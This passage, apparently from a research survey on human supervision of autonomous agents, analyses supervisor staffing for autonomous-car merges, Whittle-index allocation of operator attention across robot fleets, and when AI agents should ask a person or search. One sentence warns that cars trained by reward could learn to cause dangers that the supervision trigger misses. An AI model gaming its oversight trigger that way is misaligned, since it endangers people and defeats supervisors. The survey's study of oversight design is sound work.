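With no cooperating cars, this is d. With 5 cooperating cars and a d of 0.1, it is (1 − 0.9^6) ÷ 6, or 0.078, which is 21.9% lower than with none.

### Why more autonomous cars can mean fewer calls for each

The paper turns this into an upper bound on the chance of a call by adding up the probabilities for all the human-driven cars. The bound is loose because it counts the same merge several times when several cars are within reach. On a loop with 16 cars, 11 of them driven by humans, the bound is 0.86 with cooperation. Without cooperation it is at least 1.1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

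The same assumptions also give an exact answer, because only the car closest to the merge point matters. If that car cooperates, it holds back everyone behind it. If it has a human driver and is within reach, it causes a call. Therefore,

chance of a call = share of highway cars with human drivers × chance that any car is within reach

With 16 cars and a reach of 0.1, the chance that at least one car is within reach is 1 − 0.9^16, or 81%. If 11 of the 16 have human drivers and the other five are connected and cooperate, the chance of a call is 56%. Without cooperation, it would be 69%, ignoring the few metres that each of the five occupies.

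The table applies this to an invented highway where 1,000 cars merge each hour and the ramps and the loop have the same share of autonomous cars.

| Share of cars that are autonomous | Calls per hour, unconnected | Calls per hour, connected | Calls per hour, cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 204 | 179 | 153 |
| 50% | 407 | 285 | 204 |
| 75% | 611 | 258 | 153 |

As more cars become autonomous, there are more merges to supervise but fewer human drivers on the highway to cause calls to supervisors. If the autonomous cars are unconnected, only the first effect operates, so calls rise in proportion to adoption. If they cooperate, the total number of calls is the same at 75% adoption as at 25%, so each supervisor can cover about three times as many cars.

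In the simple calculation, the total number of calls peaks when autonomous cars make up about 59% of traffic if they are connected, and 50% if they cooperate. Hickert and colleagues found a similar shift. Their coverage was worst when human-driven and autonomous cars were about equally common, and cooperation moved that low point to an earlier stage of adoption. They left the reason for future study.

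It also suggests that cooperation helps least when fleets are new. At 5% adoption, cooperating cars would make only 5% fewer calls than unconnected ones. A company with a few hundred unproven cars would therefore need almost as many supervisors per car as if the cars didn't cooperate. Yet this is when the researchers hope supervision will make imperfect agents easier to use.

### When traffic bunches up

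Cooperation prevents more calls if human-driven cars gather behind the cooperating car, as they would if it slowed down. Hickert and colleagues model this by assuming that human drivers are most likely to be right behind the nearest cooperating car and steadily less likely to be farther back. For a loop of 16 cars and a reach of 0.1, the probability that one human-driven car causes a call falls by 44% with 5 cooperating cars and by 68% with 15. The formula for randomly scattered cars gives reductions of 22% and 49%.

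When the reach is only 0.01 of the loop, the result depends almost entirely on whether traffic bunches. Five cooperating cars reduce the probability by 30% if it does, but by only 2% if it doesn't, because a cooperating car is seldom in such a short gap. The researchers expect real traffic to lie between these two cases.

They also tested whether cars could learn to cooperate. In a simulation with 32 vehicles on a 3.2-kilometre loop, they trained between one and five autonomous cars by trial and error, rewarding speed and penalising every moment a merging car needed its supervisor. Supervision time was a double-digit percentage lower than with the same number of connected cars, even though the trained cars didn't share their plans. This training is reasonable when the trigger for supervision is a conservative geometric rule. If the trigger misses some dangers, cars could earn the same reward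 by learning to cause those dangers.

### From 90% coverage to 99.9999%

In the paper's results for traffic in which 30% of cars are autonomous, a team of supervisors covers 99.9999% of calls with cooperation and just over 90% without it. The paper's chart of coverage at different adoption levels uses 45 supervisors, and MIT News describes the cooperative case as one supervisor for every 47 autonomous vehicles. Together, these figures would mean about 2,100 autonomous vehicles, which at 30% adoption suggests traffic of about 7,000 vehicles an hour instead of the 10,000 in the paper's first examples.

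By the Erlang formula, a team of 45 covers 90% of calls when the offered load is about 44, and 99.9999% when it is about 20. Cooperation therefore has to reduce the load by only a little more than half to cut the share of missed calls by a factor of about 100,000, because the lower load leaves the team with spare capacity.

This makes the result very sensitive to how well cooperation works. If the load fell by 30%, to 31, the same 45 people would miss about 0.4% of calls, thousands of times as many as the headline figure implies. The exact calculation gives a 30% reduction at this level of adoption when cooperating cars replace unconnected ones and traffic doesn't bunch.

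### The same cars in Californian traffic

The 2024 simulation is a better test because it has several lanes and uses traffic counts from highway sensors. The table gives Hickert and colleagues' results for Los Angeles County.

| Share of cars that are autonomous | Average supervisors busy (peak), unconnected | Connected | Cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8.1 (32) | 7.0 (29) | 7.0 (25) |
| 50% | 16.2 (48) | 11.5 (41) | 11.3 (36) |
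| 75% | 24.2 (67) | 13.0 (49) | 12.0 (38) |

The results support the central claim. As adoption rises from 25% to 75%, the peak number of autonomous cars on the county's interstates triples, from about 5,100 to 15,300, but the peak number of supervisors for cooperating cars rises only from 25 to 38. However, the number of supervisors doesn't fall after 50% adoption, although the loop calculation predicts that it will.

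Most of the saving also comes from cars sharing plans (connection) rather than making room (cooperation). At 75% adoption, connection alone accounts for 92% of the reduction in average workload in Los Angeles County and 85% in Orange County. In San Bernardino County, cooperation adds nothing. Cooperation does lower the peak workload in Los Angeles County from 49 to 38, which matters for staffing. But a peak from a single simulated day is a noisy measure, and in San Bernardino County at 50% adoption, the peak was higher with cooperation.

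One explanation may be that these cars cooperated differently from those in the loop model. They moved to the next lane when there was space, which cleared their place at the merge point but let the human driver behind them move forward. The cars in the loop model hold that driver back. The milder cooperation reduced average traffic speed by about 3% at most, and the simulation can't show how much stronger cooperation would slow traffic.

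The researchers found that, with the same number of supervisors, cooperating cars improved coverage by an average of 3.67 "nines" compared with unconnected cars (going from 99% to 99.9% is one nine). This gain includes the benefit of being connected as well as the benefit of cooperating.

### What the merging results assume

All these numbers come from equations and simulations, and several of the assumptions behind them favour cooperation. In a single lane, one slow car holds back every car behind it, but on a real highway an impatient driver can overtake and cut back in just before the merge point. The loop model also excludes merge points that are routinely congested, where cars wait at the end of the ramp and stay within reach for much longer. A car that stops on a fast highway to let another in may be hit from behind. Cooperation across a whole highway also requires rival companies'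 cars to give way to each other.

Sharing plans also makes the number of calls depend on a network. If the network fails, all the connected cars lose the ability to share plans at once. On the invented highway at 75% adoption, calls would jump from 153 an hour to 611, and supervisors who relied on the same network would lose contact with the cars at the same time. Companies would have to staff for that surge or have a way to keep cars off the ramps until the connection returned.

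Finally, coverage only measures whether a supervisor is free, so 99.9999% coverage doesn't mean that 99.9999% of merges end well.

### Robots that look safe to their supervisor

Many supervisors watch several robots and have to judge for themselves when to step in. They intervene when a robot looks about to crash, even when it would have swerved in time. McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, tried to reduce these needless interventions by making robots turn away before their supervisor would start to worry.

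They began with the robot's safe set, the positions and headings from which it can still avoid an obstacle. A supervisor has their own idea of this set, which may be smaller because they underestimate how sharply the robot can turn or prefer a wider margin. If robots always stay within the supervisor's version when they have detected an obstacle, the supervisor can conclude that a robot crossing its boundary hasn't detected the obstacle and needs help.

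Twelve people each drove a simulated robot for a minute to get a feel for it, then watched robots head towards obstacles and marked where they would step in. A program compared each person's points with a library of possible turning abilities and chose the ability that best fit them. It set the boundary of the learned safe set at that person's average intervention point.

In the main task, robots crossed a screen with ten obstacles and had a 20% chance of failing to detect each obstacle in their path. The supervisor could remove an obstacle for half the penalty of a crash, but another then appeared elsewhere. Each person supervised three kinds of team. Standard robots turned at the last safe moment, learned robots turned at the boundary fitted to that person, and cautious robots treated every obstacle as twice its real size.

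| Robots' behaviour | Average needless interventions per trial | Compared with standard | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.54 | 100% | 100% |
| Learned from the supervisor | 7.31 | 58% | 55% |
| Cautious | 4.68 | 37% | 29% |

The learned boundary led to significantly fewer needless interventions than the standard one, and the predictions from the earlier task were quite accurate. But robots that were simply cautious did at least as well as those using the learned boundary, with no significant difference. People did not trust the robots with the learned boundary significantly more than the standard ones, and showed no clear preference for them over the cautious ones.

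The learned robots were at a disadvantage because they turned at the supervisor's average intervention point, so about half of that person's interventions would come before the turn. McPherson and colleagues calculate that moving the boundary out by two standard deviations would avoid over 97% of the recorded intervention points but make detours longer. For 9 of the 11 people in the analysis, the learned robots already took shorter detours than the cautious ones, so learning may be worthwhile where long detours are a problem. On a highway, the equivalent of a detour is slowing down earlier and leaving bigger gaps, which would spare the supervisor some interventions but delay the traffic behind.

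## When several agents need attention, which comes first?

The staffing formulas treat all calls alike. The order of calls matters only when agents compete for attention, so ranking them carefully helps little if supervisors can answer 99.9% of calls immediately. It helps much more when a fleet has few supervisors or calls surge. Sending help wherever the next minute of supervision would prevent the most harm can be short-sighted, because an agent that is doing well now may need a long rescue later if nobody attends to it.

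### A fleet of robots that get stuck

In *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021) look further ahead. They consider K robots and M supervisors, using delivery robots in a city as their example. Each robot has to pass a series of waypoints and is either normal or stuck, perhaps in a pothole or because it has lost track of its position. At each step, a normal robot may reach the next waypoint, stay where it is or get stuck, with known probabilities that depend on whether a supervisor is driving it remotely. A stuck robot stays stuck until someone helps it.

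Each robot incurs a penalty at every step until it reaches its goal, and later penalties count somewhat less than immediate ones. The task is to choose up to M robots to help at each step to minimize the total expected penalty.

In principle, a computer can work out the best choice for every situation the fleet could be in, but the number of situations grows rapidly with the number of robots. With seven waypoints, each robot has 15 possible states: normal or stuck at each waypoint, or finished. Each added robot therefore multiplies the number of combinations by 15, so two robots have 225, four have about 50,000 and nine have about 38 billion. For each combination, the computer must also compare the ways to assign supervisors, and there are 84 ways to assign three supervisors to nine robots.

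### Restless bandits

The shortcut comes from the mathematics of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". In the classic problem, a gambler plays one of several machines at a time, while the others stay as they are. Gittins and Jones found that one can calculate a number for each machine without considering the others (Niño-Mora, 2023, *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*). If later winnings count for less than earlier ones, always playing the machine with the highest number is optimal.

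A robot's situation keeps changing while its supervisor is busy elsewhere. In the 1980s, Peter Whittle extended the problem to cover such cases, called "restless" bandits, for which the simple rule is no longer guaranteed to be optimal. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis later proved that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, so no practical method is likely to solve every large case exactly.

Whittle's approximation requires only that M supervisors are busy on average, rather than at most M at every moment. One can then consider each robot separately, with a fixed penalty for every minute of attention it receives. The Whittle index of a robot's current state is the penalty at which helping it and leaving it alone are equally good. Supervisors go to the M robots with the highest indices, as long as those are above zero. For nine robots with 15 states each, this takes 135 indices instead of a plan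 for 38 billion combinations of states.

### Why the stuck robot may have to wait

Suppose one supervisor is responsible for two robots. Robot A is stuck, which adds a penalty of 1 per minute. Each minute of help has a 10% chance of freeing it, and once free it adds no further penalty. Each minute's penalty counts for 10% less than the previous minute's, so the total for a robot that stays stuck forever is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10.

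If a supervisor helps A until it is no longer stuck, the expected cost is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or 5.26. If attention also costs 0.9 per minute, each minute costs 1.9 instead of 1, and the total rises to 10. Leaving A stuck also costs 10, so A's index is 0.9.

Robot B is still moving but has reached a busy crossing. Alone, it has a 50% chance of getting across in the next minute and a 50% chance of getting stuck like A. With a supervisor, it is certain to get across. If the penalty for using the supervisor's attention is more than 0.9 per minute, rescuing B after a failure isn't worthwhile, so a failure means a loss of 10. That loss is discounted to 9 because it begins a minute later, and the 50% chance of failure halves it to 4.5. B's index is therefore 4.5, and the supervisor should help B first, even though A is already stuck.

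Calculating the two-robot problem directly confirms this. Helping B first leads to an expected cost of 5.7, compared with 8.6 for helping A first. But the order depends on how quickly a supervisor can free a stuck robot:

| Chance of freeing a stuck robot in a minute | Index of A (stuck) | Index of B (at the crossing) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 75% | 6.8 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 9.0 | 0.8 |

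When rescues are slow, prevention comes first. When they are quick, the supervisor can free A and still rescue B cheaply if it fails.

### How close to the best plan?

Dahiya and colleagues compared the index with the optimum in 100 simulated cases with up to four robots and two supervisors. The index's cost was at most 1.13 times the optimum, and the gap widened as the number of robots per supervisor grew. For larger fleets, where they couldn't calculate the optimum, they compared the index with simpler rules. The table lists the rules from lowest cost to highest.

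| Rule | Who gets help | Time to choose, 3 supervisors and 9 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Whittle index | The robots with the highest indices | 1.7 microseconds |
| Benefit-maximising | The robots that gain most now, if attention is free from then on | 4.9 microseconds |
| Short-sighted | The best choice for the next one or two steps, if nobody helps afterwards | 0.64 seconds (one step), 62 seconds (two steps) |
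| Reactive | Any stuck robot, chosen at random if there are too many | Not reported |

The index rule is fast because a computer works out the indices in advance and then only has to compare them. The benefit-maximising rule is also practically instant, so the index rule's advantage over it is lower cost. In the two-robot example, the benefit-maximising rule would value a minute of help at about 0.5 for A and 2.4 for B. That order is right, but the rule undervalues prevention because it assumes a supervisor will always be available for a rescue.

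These robots were much less reliable than any a company would put on public roads. For one of the two types of fault, a robot on its own had a 20% to 50% chance of getting stuck at each step. In a fleet that rarely fails, few robots would need help at once, and the choice of rule would matter less.

Theory suggests that the index works better in large fleets. Whittle conjectured that its average result per robot approaches the optimum as the numbers of robots and supervisors grow in proportion, and later researchers proved this under certain conditions. As with pooling, in a large fleet of independent robots, the number of robots whose index exceeds a given threshold stays close to its average. Limiting the average number of supervisors in use therefore has nearly the same effect as limiting the number at every moment.

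### Robots without a single price

The index only makes sense if, once a rising penalty for using human attention makes helping a robot not worthwhile, raising the penalty further never makes help worthwhile again. Robots that meet this condition are called indexable.

A change to the example shows how it can fail. Suppose helping B across also costs 3, because a remote driver crosses slowly and holds up traffic. If attention is free, it is better to let B try alone and rescue it if it fails, which costs 2.4 on average. At a price of 1 per minute, a rescue is no longer worthwhile, so going alone costs 4.5, while helping B across costs 4. At a price of 2, helping B across costs 5, so B should go alone again. Helping B across is the better choice at a price of 1 but not at 0 or 2, so no single number describes the value of help.

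Dahiya and colleagues found such cases uncommon in their model. They generated 1,000 random cases and checked them at three discount factors, which set how much a cost counts if it comes one step later.

| Discount factor | Indexable cases out of 1,000 | Cases that met the researchers' condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 999 | 700 |
| 0.95 | 992 | 607 |
| 0.99 | 940 | 452 |

The last column shows the result of a quick test; passing it guarantees indexability. Robots always pass if help moves them on to the next waypoint. If help only resets them where they are, they pass as long as they don't fail too often and help works often enough. Failing the test is only weak evidence against indexability, since about 89% of the cases that failed at a discount factor of 0.99 were indexable. The original version of the crossing example also fails the test.

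*Testing Indexability and Computing Whittle and Gittins Index in Subcubic Time* (2022) provides an algorithm that checks directly whether a robot's model is indexable. If it isn't, the usual ways of calculating the index may give meaningless numbers. Niño-Mora describes an alternative index that he developed with Dimitris Bertsimas, which doesn't require indexability. An operator could also use the benefit-maximising rule, which came second in the simulations and works whether or not a robot is indexable.

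Even when every robot has an index, a ranking calculated one agent at a time can be wrong. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* proves that no such ranking is always optimal when agents can also search for answers themselves.

### Timetables for attention

Another approach is to calculate a timetable for the supervisor's attention. Crandall and colleagues did this for the search task in which people did worse with eight robots than with six. They sorted robots into five states, such as waiting for a destination or needing a new route, and looked for the best priority order for each minute of the eight-minute mission. Robots that were making good progress always came last, which left 24 possible orders for each minute and about 110 billion timetables for the whole mission. They searched these with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates.

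The resulting timetable gave low priority to sending robots into the building during the last three minutes, when people had tended to send too many. A simulation predicted that the timetable would raise the score by nearly three points and more than halve the number of robots lost. But when people had to follow it, they scored no better than when they chose for themselves, partly because they needed longer to understand the situation of a robot they hadn't picked. The Whittle index rule has the same weakness, because it can reassign supervisors at every step and Dahiya and colleagues' model includes no penalty for switching.

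### How long to look

Sometimes the supervisor also has to decide how long to spend on each item. Srivastava, Surana and Bullo, in *Adaptive Attention Allocation in Human-Robot Systems*, consider a person who checks images from several places for anything unusual. As the person spends more time on an image, the chance of a correct answer hardly rises at first, then climbs steeply and finally levels off.

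With such a curve, dividing time equally can be wasteful. On one curve in their examples, the chance of a correct answer is 27% after 4 units of time and 95% after 8. Someone with 8 units and two such images can expect 0.54 correct answers by splitting the time evenly, but 0.95 by spending it all on one image and skipping the other. In a larger example, the person has 25 units of time for ten images, but reaching even a 50% chance on each would take 40, so the best plan has to skip some.

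The method also schedules rests to keep the person's recent workload within a chosen range. As items arrive faster, the total benefit per hour rises until a new item arrives, on average, just as the person finishes the last one, and then levels off. These results come from calculations with assumed curves, not from experiments with people. Skipping items is unacceptable when each one could involve a serious accident, so the method lets an operator mark some as mandatory.

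### Planning routes so that calls don't overlap

If robots' routes are known in advance, a planner can keep them from needing help at the same time. Suppose two robots each have a ten-minute route and both need the same supervisor from minute 4 to minute 6. If one robot waits two minutes, the supervisor can help them in turn, and both finish within 12 minutes. If one robot can instead take a detour around the difficult stretch that adds only one minute, both can finish within 11. But the detour also changes when that robot reaches any later difficult stretch, which may create a new conflict.

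With two robots, the planner can map the scheduling problem by plotting one robot's progress on each axis. Points where both robots would need help at once are blocked, and any path from start to finish that avoids them is a workable timetable. Where the path runs parallel to one axis, the other robot is waiting. Each extra robot adds a dimension, so large fleets need approximate methods.

*Scheduling Operator Assistance for Shared Autonomy in Multi-Robot Teams* (Cai, Dahiya and colleagues, 2022) studies a related problem, in which one person can speed up any robot's current task by driving it remotely. The paper proves that finding the schedule that finishes all missions soonest is NP-hard, so the time needed to solve it exactly probably grows very quickly with the size of the problem. Its faster method starts with a simple schedule and repeatedly removes periods of help that block better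 ones.

Planning ahead could be especially useful for highway merges, because a car on the on-ramp can't wait for a supervisor. A car that would reach the ramp when every supervisor is busy could slow down on an ordinary street beforehand. The same team could then supervise merges that it would otherwise miss. This only works if cars can lose a few seconds safely and the system can predict when a supervisor will be free.

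### Learning from the supervisor's choices

All these methods need a model of what happens to each robot with and without help. *Scaled Autonomy* (Swamy, Reddy and colleagues, 2019) does without one by learning which robot a particular person would choose. The person first supervises four robots, few enough to watch at once. A program learns to score each robot's situation in a way that explains the person's choices, then uses the scores to choose for that person in a fleet of twelve.

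The program treats each choice as a comparison. If someone helps robot 1 and not robot 2, this means only that robot 1 seemed more urgent; robot 2 may also have needed help. In a simulation with an artificial supervisor, the method's choice of robot matched the supervisor's true scores 79% of the time. A simpler method that treated every robot left alone as not needing help matched them only 32% of the time.

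Twelve people then supervised twelve simulated robots in a video game with hazards. Teams performed significantly better when the program switched people between robots than when people chose which robot to control. In a pilot version that only highlighted the suggested robot, people tended to get confused. The learned scores differed from person to person. One participant's program favoured robots near the goal, because the robots trained on that participant's driving couldn't finish the task.

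The main drawback is that the program can only be as good as the judgement of the people it learns from. If they overlook a danger while supervising four robots, the program will learn to overlook it when there are twelve. The method therefore suits visible problems, such as a robot stuck in a corner, better than rare failures that give little warning.

### When nobody knows the failure rates

Dahiya and colleagues assume the probabilities are known and suggest estimating them from records. This is feasible when robots often get stuck but much harder when accidents are rare. To be 95% confident that a car fails in fewer than one merge in 100,000, a company needs about 300,000 merges without a failure, and a software update may change the rate. Small changes can also make a model's predictions wrong. Between Crandall and colleagues' two experiments, a more sensitive mouse wheel cut the time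 for one task from 20 seconds to 15, enough to invalidate their original forecast.

Researchers have recently developed methods for learning the probabilities during operation. Akbarzadeh, Adulyasak and Delage (2024), in *Risk-Aware Decision Making in Restless Bandits*, use Thompson sampling, in which a computer repeatedly draws a plausible set of probabilities from what it has learned and acts as if they were true. They prove that the total loss, compared with knowing the probabilities from the start, grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so the limit on the average loss per round halves when there are four times as many rounds. *Online Learning of Whittle Indices for Restless Bandits with Non-Stationary Transition Kernels* (2025) also allows the probabilities to drift over time, as they might when the weather or the software changes. Cai (2023), in *Online Scheduling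 of Operator Assistance for Multi-Robot Teams*, extends the scheduling problem to robots with uncertain abilities and task times.

If supervisors always help at a certain junction, the company never learns how well its cars would do there alone. To find out during operation, it has to leave a few cars unassisted, which is reasonable if the worst outcome is a late parcel but not if it is a crash. For dangerous situations, the estimates would have to come largely from simulations or closed tracks.

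Supervisors' abilities may be unknown as well. Dahiya and colleagues treat all supervisors as identical, but *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models*, by Costen, Rigter and colleagues, allows for fatigue and skill that the system can't observe directly. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) assigns each failure to a supervisor based on what the repair requires, the person's abilities and past success, and everyone's current workload.

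### Robots that fail together

The index also depends on robots being independent. Suppose a robotaxi stops in a narrow street and nine others have to wait behind it. Helping the first one frees all ten, but an index calculated from that car alone counts only its own delay. An operator could fix this case by treating the queue as a single agent, if the software detects that the stops are connected.

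Surges are harder to handle. Whittle's approximation limits the number of busy supervisors only on average, so for a team of 10 it would allow 30 to be busy in one minute and none in the next two. This is harmless when calls are spread out but badly wrong when most of the fleet calls at once. The indices still rank the robots, but they were calculated for a normal day, so they may give too little priority to prevention when a robot that gets stuck will wait much longer for rescue.

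### Average cost and rare disasters

Dahiya and colleagues' simulations penalize delay. A normal step adds a penalty of 2, a stuck step adds 4, and a supervisor's help adds 0.75. The simulated robots cannot hit anyone. An operator could add a very large penalty for a crash, but the ranking would then depend heavily on a tiny probability. If a crash carries a penalty of 10 million and has a one-in-a-million chance of happening in the next minute, it adds 10 to the expected penalty for leaving the robot alone. If the true chance is three times higher, it adds 30.

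Minimising the average also treats a small, certain loss like a rare, enormous one. Suppose one robot will certainly lose 1.1 if left alone, while another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000. The second robot's average loss is 1, so under the usual rule the operator helps the first. Akbarzadeh and colleagues let an operator give extra weight to large losses, which can reverse that choice. They establish conditions under which a Whittle index still exists, and they tested the method on simulated machine replacement and patient scheduling. However, the method applies the extra weight to each robot separately, so ten crashes at once count no more than ten unrelated crashes.

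A company may instead want to reach a required level of safety with as few supervisors as possible. Witter and Hellerstein (2024) study this kind of problem in *Minimizing Cost Rather Than Maximizing Reward in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*. In one of their examples, the usual index rule is optimal for a fixed budget, but the equivalent rule for reaching a target at the lowest cost gives the worst possible solution. A company therefore can't rely on a ranking that makes the best use of ten supervisors to determine whether eight would be enough.

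## When should an agent ask for help and when should it carry on?

An agent that lacks information can ask a person, look for the answer itself, guess, or work on something else. The agents' choices determine how many questions their supervisors receive, and each question takes attention that other agents may need.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and helped to schedule meetings. For each message, it estimated the probability p that the user wanted to make an appointment. It then opened the calendar, asked the user or did nothing, depending on which had the highest expected value:

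expected value = p × value if the user wants help + (1 − p) × value if the user doesn't

Here is an example with invented values:

| Action | Value if the user wants help | Value if the user doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |

With these values, the program should do nothing if p is below 33%, open the calendar if p is above 78%, and ask in between. Interrupting someone is more disruptive when they are concentrating. If this lowers both values for asking by 0.1, the program should ask only when p is between 44% and 67%. LookOut's questions also disappeared after a while if the user was too busy to respond, but stayed longer when the user was more likely to want help.

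### When nobody answers

Letting a question expire is harmless if doing nothing is safe. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes a case where doing nothing wasn't safe. For more than six months, a research group at the University of Southern California used software assistants that told one another whether their users would be on time for meetings. In an early version, an assistant would ask its user a question and wait indefinitely for an answer while everyone else waited in the meeting room. The researchers then had assistants decide for themselves after five minutes. One wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another followed a rule it had learned and delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

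The researchers solved this by planning a sequence of steps in advance. In their notation, H(5)A means the human has five minutes to decide, after which the agent decides. Longer plans can include postponing the meeting to give the human more time. The value of a plan depends on how good each party's decisions are, how soon the human is likely to respond and how much harm the delay causes.

Suppose a good decision earns 10 points and each minute of waiting subtracts 0.1 points. The user makes a good decision 95% of the time and the agent 70%. The user has a 60% chance of answering within five minutes, in which case the answer takes 2.5 minutes on average. Otherwise it takes an hour.

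| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| The agent decides at once | 7.0 |
| The agent waits for the user, however long it takes | 6.95 |
| The agent waits five minutes, then decides | 8.15 |

The time limit works well here because the agent's own decisions are fairly good. If they were worth −5 on average, the plan with a time limit would be worth only 3.35, and the agent should keep waiting. Scerri and colleagues also let users forbid particular actions, which matters most when a mistake would be serious. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests using similar plans for modern software agents, provided the plans account for whether an action is reversible and whether the agent has permission to take it.

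### Searching while a question waits

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* extends this reasoning to several agents that share one person. In its main example, a manager has several agents, each handling a different purchase and missing one requirement, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. In each period, an agent can either search old records once or do one unit of other work, such as comparing costs. It can also send the manager a question and keep searching or working until the answer comes. If it finds the answer first, it withdraws the question. The manager is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Delays, searches, notifications and answers each carry a penalty, and a central program chooses the agents' actions to keep the total low.

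Each failed search makes it less likely that the answer is on record at all. Let p be the probability that it is on record, and s the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failures,

chance that the next search succeeds = p × s × (1 − s)^k ÷ (1 − p + p × (1 − s)^k)

Suppose p is 60% and s is 50%. Out of 100 such tasks, 60 have an answer on record, and the first search finds 30 of them. That leaves 70 tasks, 30 of which have an answer on record, so the second search finds 15, a success rate of 21%. The third search finds seven or eight among the remaining 55 tasks, a success rate of 14%.

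An agent with no other work and a question already waiting should search again if

chance of success × (cost of an answer + cost of one period's delay ÷ chance that the person is available) > cost of a search

Suppose an answer from the person and a period's delay each carry a penalty of 1, and the person is available half the time. A successful search then avoids a penalty of 3. If each search carries a penalty of 0.1, it is worthwhile as long as its chance of success is above 3.3%. The fifth search has a 4.3% chance and the sixth 2.2%, so the agent should stop searching after five failures. When it should first send the question depends on the penalty for notifying the person. It should ask at once if that penalty is 1.5 or less, but only after three failed searches if it is 8.

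### Why a busy agent may ask sooner

An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask for help earlier than an idle agent would, because it can do that work while waiting for an answer but not while searching.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the answer is on record, and that a single search is sure to find it if it is. The other costs are the same as before, and a notification costs 1. An agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if that fails, so the person has to answer half the time. An agent with one unit of work left should ask immediately. If the person is available, the agent does its work while they answer. If the person is unavailable, it searches, and withdraws the question if the search succeeds. The person then has to answer 75% of the time.

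If the agent had to stop searching once it had asked, it would do better to search first. Being able to withdraw a question therefore creates more work for the person, even though it lowers the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55. That saving depends on the price set for the person's time, and searching first would be cheaper again if each answer cost more than 1.2 instead of 1. A company that underestimates the cost of a person's time will have agents that ask too much, although a low number of questions doesn't show that agents are using that time well.

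### Why no ranking of questions is always right

The best question to answer first can depend on which other questions are waiting. The paper shows this with three tasks whose only remaining step is to find the missing requirement. In this example, the person is always available, and one search is sure to find the answer if it is on record.

| Task | Cost of each period's delay | Chance that the answer is on record |
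|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first, for an expected total cost of 6.10 instead of 6.14. B will search in the meantime and probably fail, but making it wait another period adds little to the total. If C is waiting too, the person should answer B first, for an expected total cost of 7.36 instead of 7.65. A will probably find its own answer in the meantime, so the person can answer C next. Answering A first would probably leave both B and C waiting.

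Nothing about A or B has changed, so no score calculated from each task alone, such as a Whittle index, can give the right order in both cases. Such scores can still be useful approximations. In this example, the wrong choice is less than 1% worse than the right one with two tasks and about 4% worse with three.

### A price for each pair of tasks

Finding the best plan for many tasks takes too much computation, but one or two tasks are manageable. The paper's Pairwise Coordination Policy first calculates the lowest expected cost of each task on its own, and then of each pair of tasks sharing one person. The difference is the price of sharing:

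price for a pair = cost of the two tasks sharing a person − cost of each with its own person

Suppose two tasks both need the person and have no other work left. Each period of delay costs 4 for one task and 1 for the other, and the person is available half the time. The less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so the extra cost for this pair is 2. The policy estimates the total cost of any situation by adding the costs of the individual tasks and the extra costs for all the pairs. In each period it chooses the actions that minimise the immediate cost plus the estimated cost of what follows.

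The policy is optimal when at most two requirements are missing. It is within a factor of two of optimal when no search can succeed and every answer has to come from the person. No such general limit exists for cases where searching can still help. The paper gives a test that can confirm the policy is close to optimal in a particular case, but running it takes about as much computation as finding the best plan.

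The researchers tested the policy on 864 invented cases with three or four tasks, small enough to calculate the optimum.

| Rule | Average cost above the optimum | Worst case | Average saving from using the pairwise policy instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | 1.9% | – |
| Same method without the pair prices | 1.24% | 21% | 1% |
| Always ask, most urgent first | 31% | 236% | 18% |
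| Search once, then ask | 43% | 138% | 29% |
| Always ask, in random order | 59% | 331% | 31% |

Most of the saving over the three simple rules comes from weighing whether each agent should search or ask, since the method without pair prices does nearly as well. The prices matter more when more agents share the person, and they lowered costs by 12% in simulations with 48 tasks. Their benefit depends on good estimates. When the policy underestimated the person's availability by 20 percentage points, the method without pair prices did slightly better.

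The paper also reports a test of the policy with language-model agents. Each agent had to choose the cheapest of four suppliers that could deliver in time, without being told the deadline, and a script stood in for the person. When the person was rarely available and searches were cheap, the pairwise policy cost 27% less on average than always asking and 24% less than searching once. When the person was always available and searches were expensive, it cost the same as always asking. Each setting had only ten sets of four purchases, and the savings varied widely between sets.

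In the case study, the agents made all 640 supplier choices correctly and always recognised whether a search had found the deadline. The results are therefore evidence about coordination, but not about what happens when an agent mistakes an outdated document for the answer.

### Learning which cases to hand over

These models assume that the probabilities are known. In learning to defer, a program uses past cases to learn which new ones to hand to a person. A hospital program might read most scans itself and send the doubtful ones to a radiologist. In the simplest version, it hands over a case if

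probability that the program is wrong × cost of an error > cost of the person's time

According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most of this research considers one program and one person, and only recent work includes limits on people's workload.

If people can review only a fixed number of cases a day, the program should hand over those where a review is expected to save the most. The same case may therefore get a review on a quiet day but not on a busy one. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) points out that work balanced over a month may not be balanced each day. Suppose a team can review 50 cases a day, and 90 doubtful cases arrive on Monday and 10 on Tuesday. The team has enough capacity over the two days, but if every case needs a decision the same day, 40 of Monday's cases go unreviewed.

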